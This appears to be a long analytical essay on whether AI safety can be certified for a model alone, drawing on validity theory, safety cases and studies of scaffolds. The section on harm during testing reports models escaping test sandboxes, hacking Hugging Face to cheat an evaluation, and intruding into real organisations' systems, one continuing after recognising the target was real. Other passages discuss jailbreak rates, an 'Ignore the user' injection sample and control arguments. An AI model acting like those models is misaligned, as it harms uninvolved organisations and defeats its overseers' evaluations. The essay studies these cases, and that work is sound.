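Their title is broader than their argument. They say the argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias and reward hacking. They also accept that studying models makes sense when the worry is bad medical or legal advice, so the nurses' assistant that states a wrong dose is outside their main claim.

Even within misuse they allow exceptions, such as sexual material depicting children, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They originally listed intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew that after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person consented. They still think a developer may reasonably have a model refuse to generate any nudes, because that would inconvenience legitimate users much less than refusing to write any e-mails would.

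The reason for removing intimate images from the list also applies to copyrighted text. A publisher may ask for a passage from its own book, and the model can't verify who owns the rights. That leaves very few outputs that are harmful in every context. Even for these, an evaluator may not know how often a product will produce them, since the rate can change with the system prompt.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare a model that can't be misused to a computer that can't be used for bad things. The comparison is a good argument against certificates that guarantee no misuse, but few certificates guarantee that. Regulators approve cars for ordinary driving, even though a driver can deliberately crash one into a shop. A model could likewise be certified for ordinary use, but someone would first have to decide what ordinary use is.

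O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its deployment. He thinks that choosing well takes skill, and that blanket statements for or against either approach don't help. This is sensible advice, and Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of it, since they say that aligning and red teaming models is not useless.

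But the model may be the best place to prevent a harm even when the harm depends on facts outside the model. For example, a model can be trained to refuse all nudes, although the harm depends on consent. O'Keefe's reply therefore supports training models to refuse some requests, but it doesn't show that testing those refusals can certify every product that contains the model.

### Upstream and downstream safety

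Safety engineers faced a similar question about components long before language models existed. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "downstream" for the traditional approach of assessing a system in the setting where people will use it. Engineers start from a hazard, such as a syringe pump delivering a drug at the wrong rate, trace it back to possible faults, such as a sticking valve, and add controls. The same humanoid robot needs different controls in different settings. In a care home, it must limit the force it uses on frail people who may move unpredictably. In a factory, the most important control may be a way for maintenance staff to switch off its autonomy before they start work.

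AI developers mostly take an "upstream" approach to safety, testing a general model for abilities such as helping to make weapons or evading human control, with little reference to any application. McDermid and colleagues note that safety engineers may aim for no more than one dangerous failure in a million operations or hours, while attempts to get around a model's safeguards have succeeded in tens of per cent of tests. They add that this success rate might still be acceptable, depending on the use. A trick that makes the homework tutor swear is much less serious than one that makes the server agent delete a database.

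Some engineering standards let a manufacturer analyse a "safety element out of context", a component whose final use is unknown. McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult in practice. One of them advised on a flat electric motor that a carmaker might fit to each wheel, to the rear wheels only, or to the rear axle with or without a motor on each front wheel. Analysing all these possibilities was more complex than analysing one actual design. A language model can be used in far more ways than a motor.

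But engineers also recognise "particular risks", in which one failure may have far-reaching effects. For example, an aircraft engine that bursts can cut power, fuel and hydraulic lines at once. McDermid and colleagues suggest that this term best describes the dangerous abilities that Google DeepMind watches for, such as automating cyber-attacks or acquiring resources to run more copies of itself. Yet they say that, in the downstream view, nobody can assess the benefit or risk of such an ability outside an application. A model that gathers computing power could, for instance, use it to search for signs of cancer.

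That seems slightly too strict, because an evaluator may need to know something about a model's surroundings without needing to know its purpose. An aircraft designer has to know what is near the engine, but not where the plane is going or why the passengers are travelling.

The safety argument that needs the least context is what McDermid and colleagues call inability: the model can't cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. If the weights can't help anyone attack a power station, they can't do so inside the tutor or the dose assistant either, so an upstream test could support a claim about every product. McDermid and colleagues doubt that such an argument can be strong when nobody fully understands the model, because the testers may have failed to find the ability. A developer might also add tools that make up for what the weights lack. The argument can't be used once the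 model has the ability.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic reached that point in cybersecurity in 2026. Its *Project Glasswing*, published on 7 April, announced that the company did not plan to make a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers found them.

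The restriction seems to count against Narayanan and Kapoor, because Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for general release without examining each possible use. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the research group Epoch AI, supports part of that judgement. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit software flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

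Finding flaws is a different skill from exploiting them, and the evidence on it was less clear. In May, 21 notable organisations reported 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but the increase may reflect spending on the searches as well as the model's ability, since Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits. In curl, which had been heavily audited and already checked by other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

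Test conditions also limit what is known about the model's ability to attack. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Mythos Preview was a step up from earlier models and had improved significantly in simulated attacks with many stages. But according to the technology reporter Tom Quinn, the institute couldn't determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems.

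Epoch AI concluded that if such abilities became widely available, people would probably have to repair software much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. That judgement depends on who would get access and how quickly people repair software, but not on any particular use. Like the city with air defences, a world with better defences would be less vulnerable to the same model.

A simple calculation shows what such a judgement requires. Let q be the share of users who would attack someone, h the average extra harm each of them would do with the model, and b the average benefit to every other user. Leaving other effects aside, general release does more harm than good if

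qh > (1 − q)b.

If one user in 1,000 is an attacker, releasing a model does more harm than good only when the harm per attacker is more than 999 times the benefit per other user. A model can therefore be too dangerous to release even if it is safe in nearly everyone's hands. The harm includes only what attackers couldn't have done with existing tools. Narayanan and Kapoor call this marginal risk and recommend that evaluators measure it.

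The case fits their view better than it first appears. They wanted red teaming to give early warning of what attackers could do with new models, such as automating a complex cyber-attack. Anthropic also responded by choosing who could use the model, which changes the deployment context and lowers q.

A developer could instead try to remove the dangerous ability. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes alignment, which often depends on context and preferences, from hard limits that should hold even when someone tries to get around them. Developers can build such limits by controlling the training data, altering the weights or adding safeguards around the model. Removing the ability from Mythos Preview's weights would also have taken it from defenders because, as Anthropic points out, the same skills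 serve attack and defence.

### What an agent can see

Narayanan and Kapoor's other premise, that the model lacks access to the context, was more accurate for the chatbots of 2024 than it is for agents. A chatbot may receive only one request, while the server agent reads files, logs and the results of its own commands. If someone asked it to run a whole phishing campaign, it would have access to the attachment as well as the e-mail. The scaffold can also supply context. A chatbot asked to solve an equation has no information about whether the equation is a pupil's homework, but the tutor's system prompt includes that information.

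An attacker still controls much of the model's input. They can ask one model for the e-mail and make the attachment elsewhere, or claim to be running an authorised security exercise. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) makes this point about systems that infer a user's situation from the wording of a request, since anyone can lie in a request. The paper proposes checking users themselves, for example by confirming that they belong to an institution, and using the result to decide which answers they may have.

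In October 2026, Anthropic expanded a similar programme, which gives qualifying security professionals access to its most capable models with fewer blocks, in three tiers. People without such access can find the public product frustrating. Two security specialists writing for the SANS Institute tried Fable for cybersecurity and quickly hit its restrictions. Checking users reduces that problem, but it doesn't show the purpose of each request, and a qualified professional can still use the models to attack someone.

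So the premise has changed but still partly holds. Honest users can show a model much more of their situation than they could in 2024, but attackers can still hide or invent theirs. A test in which every user describes their purpose truthfully would therefore overstate how well the model can recognise misuse.

### Harm during testing

A model can also misunderstand its situation despite having plenty of information. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that the models then hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on an evaluation. No customer had asked the models to do this, and it served no product's purpose.

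Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers a search of 141,006 of the company's own test runs and describes six in which its models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were supposed to find a piece of hidden information in a fictional company's network. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. When the models reached real systems, they at first thought these were part of the exercise.

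Three models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, but continued the attack.
- **Claude Mythos 5** noted that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation.
- **An unreleased research model** concluded that its target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

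Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate is a poor guide to how these models would behave elsewhere. The rate depends on how many test environments had an open path to the internet and on the models' instructions. Anthropic also ran the tests without its public products' safeguards, which it says would have blocked the behaviour.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models followed the exercise's instructions under a false assumption. This is a reasonable account of how the attacks began, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued its attack after correctly identifying the system as real, even if it assumed that the real company was part of the exercise. The models' different reactions also suggest that the weights matter, though Anthropic warns that the three incidents were not a controlled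 comparison.

An evaluator can judge these intrusions harmful without knowing what the models were for, because it is enough to know that the systems belonged to organisations that hadn't agreed to an attack. The European Union may open investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the intrusions as early as December 2026, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

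The incidents expose a gap in certificates that cover only a product's intended use, because with some of these models the harm happened before anyone had finished deciding whether or how to offer them. The incidents don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, whose argument is mainly about misuse. Testing is itself a use, with its own users, task and oversight, so developers need evidence that a model is safe to test before they have the results of the test.

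### Three meanings of alignment

Anthropic's remark about alignment raises the question of what has to be aligned. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, point out that alignment is a relation between two things, so anyone who uses the word should say what they want to align and with what. They find three common answers:

- **Task reliability** concerns behaviour that researchers can measure locally, and asks whether it matches the developer's intentions.
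- **Social judiciousness** concerns AI systems deployed in realistic settings, and asks whether they meet some outside standard, such as not making harmful social trends worse.
- **Takeover avoidance** concerns the goals of very capable future systems, and asks whether pursuing those goals would lead them to take control from people.

The three can conflict. A video recommender may get more clicks, as its developer wants, while making its users more addicted or polarised. Reducing a model's factual errors may help society now, but some people who fear an AI takeover would object to making the model more competent without adding specific countermeasures. Jha and colleagues warn that auditors may therefore test for the wrong thing, such as demographic bias when the worry is that a model could copy itself.

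The meanings also need different amounts of context. Social judiciousness can't be a property of the weights alone, because it describes a deployed system among people. Task reliability needs at least a task and a test set-up. Takeover avoidance looks most like something an evaluator could assess in the weights, since a goal could persist from one product to another. But an agent also gets goals from its instructions, and researchers can't observe a model's lasting goals directly. Jha and colleagues say researchers instead study substitutes in present systems, such as apparent preferences.

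Whether the models in Anthropic's incidents count as "aligned" depends on which meaning of the word is used. The models pursued the task they were given, but not in the place their developer intended, so they were only partly reliable. They harmed outsiders, so they failed the social standard. Anthropic saw no evidence that any of them was pursuing a goal of its own, so the incidents give little evidence of a takeover risk. A buyer would learn almost nothing from a certificate that called these models "aligned" without saying in which sense.

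### Dangers by the context they need

Evaluators can classify dangers by which facts could change their minds about whether something is harmful. This classification goes beyond what any of these papers propose, though most of the cases come from their examples.

| What an evaluator has to know | Examples | What a test of the weights can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Only the output | Sexual images of children | Whether the model produces them, and how often in the tested set-up |
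| The action, and whether the people affected agreed to it | An agent entering another organisation's systems | How the model reacts to signs that a target is real or off limits |
| Who could get access, and how good the world's defences are | Writing attacks on software | How much the model adds to what attackers can already do |
| The product, its users and their task | A wrong drug dose, or advice that is unsafe for a vulnerable person | Error rates on similar questions |
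| The purpose of a single request | A phishing e-mail, or homework done for a pupil | Very little, because harmful and harmless requests may be identical |
| The effects of wide use on a society | Polarisation, or many people coming to write and think alike | Tendencies that might contribute, such as flattery |

Most products have dangers from several rows of the table, so a buyer usually needs more than one kind of evidence.

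## What a test result supports, and for which conditions

A buyer who has gathered several kinds of evidence still has to work out what each result supports. People who design examinations and psychological tests have long faced this problem, because an exam is meant to show more than what a candidate can do while taking it. They call this the question of validity, and they disagree about whether validity is a property of a test or of the conclusions people draw from its scores.

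### Whether validity belongs to the test

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service in the United States, published an influential account of validity in 1989. He defined validity as a judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on test scores, and restated this definition in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995). A score depends on the questions, the people who answer them and the setting, so only further research can show whether it means the same thing for other people or in another setting.

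Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, agrees that people validate interpretations and uses rather than tests, and adds that evidence for an interpretation does not by itself justify a use. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, illustrate this with the PSA blood test, which is reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because the result is often high when there is no cancer, the test leads to unnecessary biopsies, and treating the cancers it finds often doesn't help. But the same test is still useful for monitoring patients after treatment.

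Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The concept of validity*, treat validity as a property of the test. They define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A thermometer is valid for measuring temperature because heat makes the liquid inside it expand, and it stays valid even if someone misuses the reading.

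Extending this definition to AI goes beyond their article, but it would require a safety test to measure a real attribute of the model. The ability to attack software is a plausible candidate, because a model with more of it will solve more tasks in a hacking test. General safety is a poor candidate because the same answer can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another, so there may be no single attribute of the weights that causes high scores in both. Both theories therefore count against a safety score with no stated use, though for different reasons.

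The dispute is partly about what "validity" means. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that the term has come to cover two incompatible concerns, support for what a score means and support for how people use it. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), who apply validity theory to machine learning in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, regard Borsboom's and Kane's theories of validity as complementary. Borsboom's theory is about what must be true for a test to measure something, while Kane's is about how to justify a conclusion from the score. Kane's is more useful to a buyer, who has to justify a decision.

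### From a test answer to a purchase

Kane recommends writing out the whole argument from a performance to a decision, with the assumptions behind each step. Suppose a company claims that the nurses' dose assistant is safe enough for a general ward. In Kane's scheme, this claim depends on four inferences: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision.

A pharmacist scoring a model's answers could compare each dose with the hospital's guidelines, but would need rules for hard cases, such as a correct dose in the wrong unit or advice to ring the pharmacy. Testers often use a language model as the marker, and someone then has to test the marker too. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) reports such a test, from a small pilot about whether models can distinguish an instruction from text that merely contains one, such as a web page with the words "Ignore the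 user". A model marked 54 outputs and matched the author's labels 66.7% to 98.1% of the time, depending on the type of label. High agreement can be misleading, because a marker that calls everything safe will seem accurate whenever most answers are safe. In the pilot, most outputs had the same few labels, and the marker matched none of the author's labels for the outputs that the author considered risky.

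Model judges may also fail to apply a new standard fully. Reynolds cites an experiment in which researchers gave them altered definitions of safety. The judges changed about 5% of their verdicts, but applying the definitions faithfully would have changed more than 15%. If a hospital instructs such a judge to accept injection doses, the judge may still mark them down.

Generalisation goes from the marked answers to the failure rate on all questions of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe this as estimating an expected error from an average:

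R̂ = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) estimates R = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)].

Here f is the system, xᵢ is a test question, yᵢ is its correct answer and n is the number of questions. For the dose assistant, ℓ could be 1 for a wrong dose and 0 for a right one. R̂ is then the share of wrong doses in the test, and R is the share over the whole population of questions. R̂ is a sound estimate of R if the test data are independent of the model, the questions are drawn independently from one fixed population, and there are enough questions. Training the model on the test questions would violate the first condition. Together these conditions are sufficient, but weaker ones may be enough.

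Extrapolation means using a model's answers to test questions to infer how it will perform on the ward, where nurses mistype drug names, leave out a patient's weight or ask about two patients at once. Messick names two general threats to validity that apply here. A test may be too narrow, as when all its questions are complete and correctly spelled. Its scores may also depend on something irrelevant, such as clues in the wording that let a model guess the expected answer.

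In 2019, researchers followed the original procedure to build a new test set for ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs used to compare image-recognition systems. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, existing models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new set, but their ranking stayed the same. They conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better more firmly than claims about how often a model is wrong. A hospital needs to know how often an assistant is wrong, because the better of two assistants may still be too dangerous to use.

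The last inference is the decision. Freiesleben and Zezulka, following Kane, require that the decision rule reflect the costs and benefits, treat different groups fairly and have no harmful wider effects. Suppose the ward asks 200 questions a day, or 73,000 a year, and the assistant is wrong 0.1% of the time. That makes 73 wrong doses a year, of which about 7 reach a patient if the nurses catch nine in ten. Whether this is acceptable depends on how many errors the ward makes now and how serious they are. The error rate may also be much higher than average for patients with kidney disease. And if the nurses come to trust the assistant and catch only half its mistakes, about 36 wrong doses a year will reach patients, even though the assistant is no less accurate.

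Kane compares such inferences to the spans of a bridge, which no one can cross if one span fails. For the dose assistant, the weakest inference is probably the extrapolation from the test to nurses' use of the product. The company can pay for more questions and better markers, but it has to study nurses to learn how they use the product. A hospital can reject the assistant for this reason and still accept the measured error rate as accurate for the test.

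### No failures in 1,000 prompts

The generalisation step can be worked out exactly in a simple case. Suppose the assistant answers 1,000 independent test prompts with no failures. Its true failure rate, p, may still be above zero, because the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. To get a 95% upper bound, the tester finds the rate at which a clean run would have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

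The bound is therefore about 0.3%. If the true rate were any higher, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. With one failure in the 1,000 prompts, the bound would be about 0.47%. For a clean run, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts, so supporting a claim of at most one failure in a million, a target that McDermid and colleagues mention for safety engineering, would take about three million prompts without a failure.

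The calculation assumes that the results are independent. If the 1,000 prompts are 50 questions with 20 wordings each, and all the wordings of a question succeed or fail together, the tester has only 50 independent results and the bound rises to 5.8%. Reynolds had this problem in the pilot, where the 54 outputs came from only 18 test items. Treating the items as the independent units made the margins of error very wide. For four of the six types of label, the results could no longer distinguish the marker from one that gives every output the same label.

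The bound also assumes that the marker catches every wrong dose. If the marker catches only 60% of them, a run with no recorded errors supports a bound of 0.5%, and if it catches none, the run supports no bound.

A success rate per prompt can also mislead when an attacker can try repeatedly. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Some studies count one attempt per request, while others make many and count the best. If each attempt had an independent 0.3% chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore treat a success rate as an estimate of a quantity that testers must define by stating what counts as success, which population of requests they are sampling and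 what the attacker may do. Comparing rates with different definitions is like comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

### When the mix of prompts changes

As with the tutoring and server cases earlier, an overall rate depends on the mix of prompts, so even a clean test supports a bound only for the mix that the tester sampled. Suppose a chat model fails on 0.1% of ordinary prompts and on 10% of crisis prompts, such as messages from people who are thinking about suicide. If w is the share of crisis prompts, the overall failure rate is

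r = (1 − w) × 0.1% + w × 10%.

On a general chat site where 1% of prompts are about a crisis, the rate is 0.199%. On a charity's support line where 30% of prompts are about a crisis, it is 3.07%, about 15 times as high.

A clean test on the general site could easily mislead the charity. A random sample of 1,000 prompts from the site would include only about ten crisis prompts, and the model would have about a 14% chance of having no failures. If it had none, the tester would report an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, which is correct for the site but about a tenth of the charity's actual rate.

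A tester can avoid this by sampling crisis prompts separately. With 300 of them, this model would fail about 30 times, and the problem would be obvious. Random sampling from the site would take about 30,000 prompts to find that many. By sampling separately, the tester can also publish a failure rate for each kind of prompt, and each buyer can put their own value of w into the formula.

The formula assumes that crisis prompts on the support line resemble those on the chat site, which may be false if the charity's users are in greater danger. Reynolds holds that applying a result to a deployment with its own mix of cases is a new use and needs its own evidence. That rule is right for a buyer who has only an average, but it seems too strict when the tester has measured each kind of prompt separately and the buyer has good reason to think that only the proportions differ.

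### Building a context-conditional evaluation

In a context-conditional evaluation, the tester states that the result holds only for specific scaffolds, users and tasks. The tester must first name these, along with the version of the weights, the oversight and any outside facts that matter, such as the strength of the drugs in a hospital's vials. Each condition must be specific enough for a buyer to check, so the tester should write "trained nurses" rather than "responsible users".

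The tester then divides the conditions into groups whose failure rates might differ and samples enough cases from each group to get a useful bound on its failure rate. Records of real questions are better than invented questions, because people who write test questions tend to leave out confused and incomplete ones. Rare but dangerous cases need extra sampling, as the crisis prompts did.

Last, the tester lists what would void the result. A certificate for the dose assistant might include these conditions:

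| Named condition | How the tester samples within it | What voids the result |
|---|---|---|
| One version of the weights, the system prompt and the list of medicines | Tests the complete product with all three in place | An update to any of them |
| Trained nurses who confirm each dose | Recruits nurses from several wards and records which errors they catch | Use by patients, or automatic confirmation |
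| Adult general wards | Draws on real questions, with extra cases on kidney disease | Use on a children's ward |
| No more than 5% of questions about high-risk drugs | Measures a separate failure rate for these drugs | A higher share over a month |
| Vials of the listed strengths | Includes every listed strength | A new strength from the supplier |

Reynolds distinguishes four things that can change after a test: the standard for a right answer, the configured system, the marking procedure and the scheme for classifying cases. The distinction helps the tester decide what to redo. If the hospital adopts a new dosing guideline, the tester may only need to mark the old answers again. If the developer changes the weights, the tester needs new answers. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, apply a similar rule to exams that let candidates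 use an AI assistant. They measure how often the assistant could pass each question without the candidate's skill, and repeat the measurement after any change of model.

Failures found in use can also invalidate a test result. Suppose the certificate promises a failure rate of at most 0.3%, and the hospital finds eight wrong doses in the first 1,000 questions. If the true rate were 0.3%, eight or more would occur only about 1% of the time. Either the ward differs from the conditions named in the certificate or something was wrong with the test.

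How strictly to apply such rules is a matter of judgement. *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions* warns that evidence of validity does not "travel" with a test, and that an exam used to pass medical students in paediatrics may be a poor basis for licensing paediatricians. Cook and Hatala agree that, strictly speaking, evidence applies only to the purpose, context and group in which researchers collected it. But they accept that people routinely reuse old evidence, and recommend asking how much the differences between the old and new uses matter. By that standard, correcting a spelling mistake in the assistant's menu needn't void earlier test results, but a new list of medicines should.

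### Assumptions and a guarantee

Freiesleben and Zezulka summarise their approach as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M supports an inference I only together with assumptions A. A certificate can have the same form. Software engineers call a pair (A, G) a "contract" when a component must deliver the guarantee G whenever its surroundings meet the assumptions A. For a certificate, A describes K, the set of scaffolds and contexts introduced earlier, and G defines acceptable behaviour within K. The tester is responsible for showing that G holds whenever A does, and the buyer for checking that A is true of their deployment.

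One contract can replace another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. For example, a certificate for a failure rate of at most 0.2% on adult wards and at most 0.2% on children's wards can replace one for at most 0.3% on adult wards. A certificate for an average of at most 0.2% across both couldn't, because the rate on adult wards might still be above 0.3%.

A contract guarantees nothing when its assumptions are false. A developer could exploit this by including an assumption that users check every answer against an independent source, which few users do. Buyers should therefore read the assumptions before the guarantee. Engineers left a number in Ariane 5's guidance software unprotected against overflow, partly because of an assumption about horizontal speed that was true only of Ariane 4. If a contract for the guidance unit had stated that assumption, someone would have had a duty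 to compare it with the new flight path.

The car industry already divides responsibility this way. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, lets a supplier develop a "safety element out of context", such as a sensor or a chip, without knowing which car it will go into. The supplier writes down assumptions about the car and develops the part to meet them. It might assume that the car will cut a motor's power within a tenth of a second of a fault signal. The carmaker must check the assumptions against the actual design. If one is false, engineers have to assess the effect and change the part or the car.

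McDermid and colleagues found this kind of analysis complex for an electric motor with several possible positions in a car. It would be harder for a language model, partly because an assumption that nurses read each answer carefully is harder to verify than a time limit on a power cut. Another difficulty is that ISO 26262 addresses hazards from malfunctions, such as a short circuit, but a model may state a wrong dose when its hardware and software are running as designed. Carmakers have a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise because a working system isn't good enough for its task. The precedent supports dividing the work between supplier and buyer, but AI developers can't simply copy ISO 26262's methods for controlling faults.

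### Safety without stated requirements

Some people conclude that a system with no stated requirements can't be safe at all. They compare AI models with metal rods. An engineer can rate a rod for a certain load, duration and temperature range, then test whether it meets the rating. Most language models have no comparable list of what they must and must not do. On this view, a tester can find faults in a model but has no standard for passing or failing it, so calling the model "partly safe" or "good enough for consumers" is meaningless.

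This argument implies that a model without requirements is neither safe nor unsafe, because there is no standard for it to meet or fail. People who argue this way sometimes conclude that every such model is unsafe, but that doesn't follow.

The metal rod example also provides an objection to that version. Suppose a rod in a car meets a safety standard. If nobody had written the standard, the car would be exactly as safe, because the rod would break under the same loads. But it would be less sensible to rely on the rod, since nobody would have checked it against anything. Meeting a standard also doesn't make the rod safe if the standard is bad.

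As the objection says, a model can be dangerous even if nobody has written requirements for it. A wrong dose can kill a patient whether or not anyone has specified that the assistant must state correct doses. But calling a model "safe *enough*" also means setting a limit on acceptable harm, and the model's weights don't determine that limit. Nobody can properly certify a model without stated requirements, because the certificate has to include the conditions and the limit.

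### Safety cases

A test result is usually one part of the argument for releasing a system. Engineers in several industries present the whole argument as a safety case, which gives structured reasons to believe that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to AI systems that might cause a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths.

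In the safety case proposed by Clymer and colleagues, the developer first describes the whole system and its setting, including the people and software that keep it safe, and lists the outcomes to prevent. Before making any claims about the AI's behaviour, the developer must justify its assumptions about deployment, such as that companies with permission to retrain the model will obey the terms of service. The developer then divides the system into parts and considers how each part could cause a catastrophe, alone or together with others. The case covers a limited period, and extending that period requires a new assessment. Clymer and colleagues also recommend that auditors keep checking the case and revoke the certificate if new evidence undermines it.

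They suggest 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over the whole period. Tests on sample prompts alone could hardly establish this. If people use the system ten million times in that period, the chance of catastrophe per use must be no more than about one in ten billion. By the rule of dividing 3 by the number of prompts, a tester would need about 30 billion clean results to show that.

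Developers therefore need other kinds of argument, which Clymer and colleagues sort into four groups:

- **Inability:** the system couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- **Control:** it couldn't do so given the measures around it, such as monitoring.
- **Trustworthiness:** it could, but it reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- **Deference:** AI advisers that are at least as credible as human experts judge it to be safe.

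Control arguments depend heavily on the scaffold and the deployment context, whereas inability arguments, as noted earlier, need the least context.

### Open weights

Restrictions matter less when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can remove the system prompt and filters, add tools, and retrain the model to stop refusing requests. Nobody can check that all these users meet a certificate's assumptions, and the developer can't recall the files if the certificate lapses. A control argument fails for anyone who removes the controls. A trustworthiness argument may fail after retraining, because the retrained model can behave differently from the one the developer tested.

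A claim that a model is safe in every possible use must therefore rest mainly on its inability to cause a catastrophe. Clymer and colleagues describe how a developer could argue for this. A red team works out how people or AI systems might cause a catastrophe with the unrestricted model, then designs test tasks that anyone following those plans would have to be able to do. The developer trains the model to do the tasks and shows that it still fails. The argument also requires evidence that this training reliably brings out the model's abilities, and that the red team is about as good as real attackers at finding plans. The second is hard to show because attackers may later build better scaffolds than the red team tried.

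A sociology contest shows why it is risky to infer from many failed attempts that something is impossible. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models to predict how teenagers' lives had turned out, using data on more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score for predicting school grades was 0.19. Freiesleben and Zezulka don't accept that such outcomes are inherently unpredictable, because more families or better information might have improved the results. In later interviews, researchers learned that one child with better grades than predicted had strong support from people outside her immediate family, which the survey hadn't recorded. A red team's failure to get dangerous help from a model may also reflect the limits of the team's methods.

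Open weights can make it easier to certify a particular use. A hospital that runs its own copy can keep the same weights for as long as it likes, whereas a company that sells access through an API may update or withdraw its model. The hospital could also fix the system prompt and the list of medicines, and test the complete product with its own nurses. The resulting certificate would apply to that ward, but not to other people's copies of the weights.

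## Experiments on whether safety results carry over to new settings

A hospital that runs its own copy of a model can keep the tested conditions fixed, but most buyers can't. Their supplier rewrites the system prompt, new groups of people start using the product, or someone trains the weights further. A strict certificate would lapse after any of these changes, although some may make little difference. Several research groups have measured how much such changes matter, mostly by changing one condition at a time.

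### New scaffolds

Vishwarupe and colleagues first checked what 16 widely used benchmarks measure. Two trained coders from outside the research team scored each benchmark on eight features of a model's work with users, from 0 (absent) to 2 (explicitly measured). They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. None of the benchmarks measured whether an answer helps the user check it, for example by stating its assumptions. Only τ-bench, a test of tool-using agents, measured even indirectly how far users can steer the model's work. Scores on these benchmarks therefore provide little evidence about whether nurses could catch the dose assistant's mistakes.

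The researchers then gave three models 15 questions about medicine, law and technology under four different system prompts, which made 180 transcripts. One prompt set up a plain chatbot. The others told the model to ask clarifying questions first, to propose a plan and wait for approval, or to help the user check the answer. Two coders scored the transcripts without knowing which prompt the model had received. On the 12 questions that left out important information, the average scores for helping users check an answer were:

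| Model | Plain chatbot | Clarify first | Plan and confirm | Help the user check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The last prompt raised Claude to the maximum score but had no measurable effect on GPT-4o. Llama did best as a plain chatbot, though its differences could be due to chance (p = 0.063). A buyer would have chosen Llama after comparing the plain chatbots but Claude after comparing the models under the last prompt. Each average came from only 12 questions, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect on GPT-4o. It also measured support for checking answers, which is only one part of safety.

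Gringras ran a much larger study, with six models and 60,112 scored answers. Its four benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, refusing the right requests, and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user thinks. Each model answered directly and in three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first answer. In map-reduce, the model splits a question into parts, answers each separately and combines the results.

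On average, 75.9% of the direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% under ReAct, 75.0% under the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% under map-reduce. Before collecting the data, Gringras chose a difference of two percentage points as the limit for treating two set-ups as equivalent. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold both met that standard. This is the best evidence so far that an average safety score can stay about the same when the scaffold changes.

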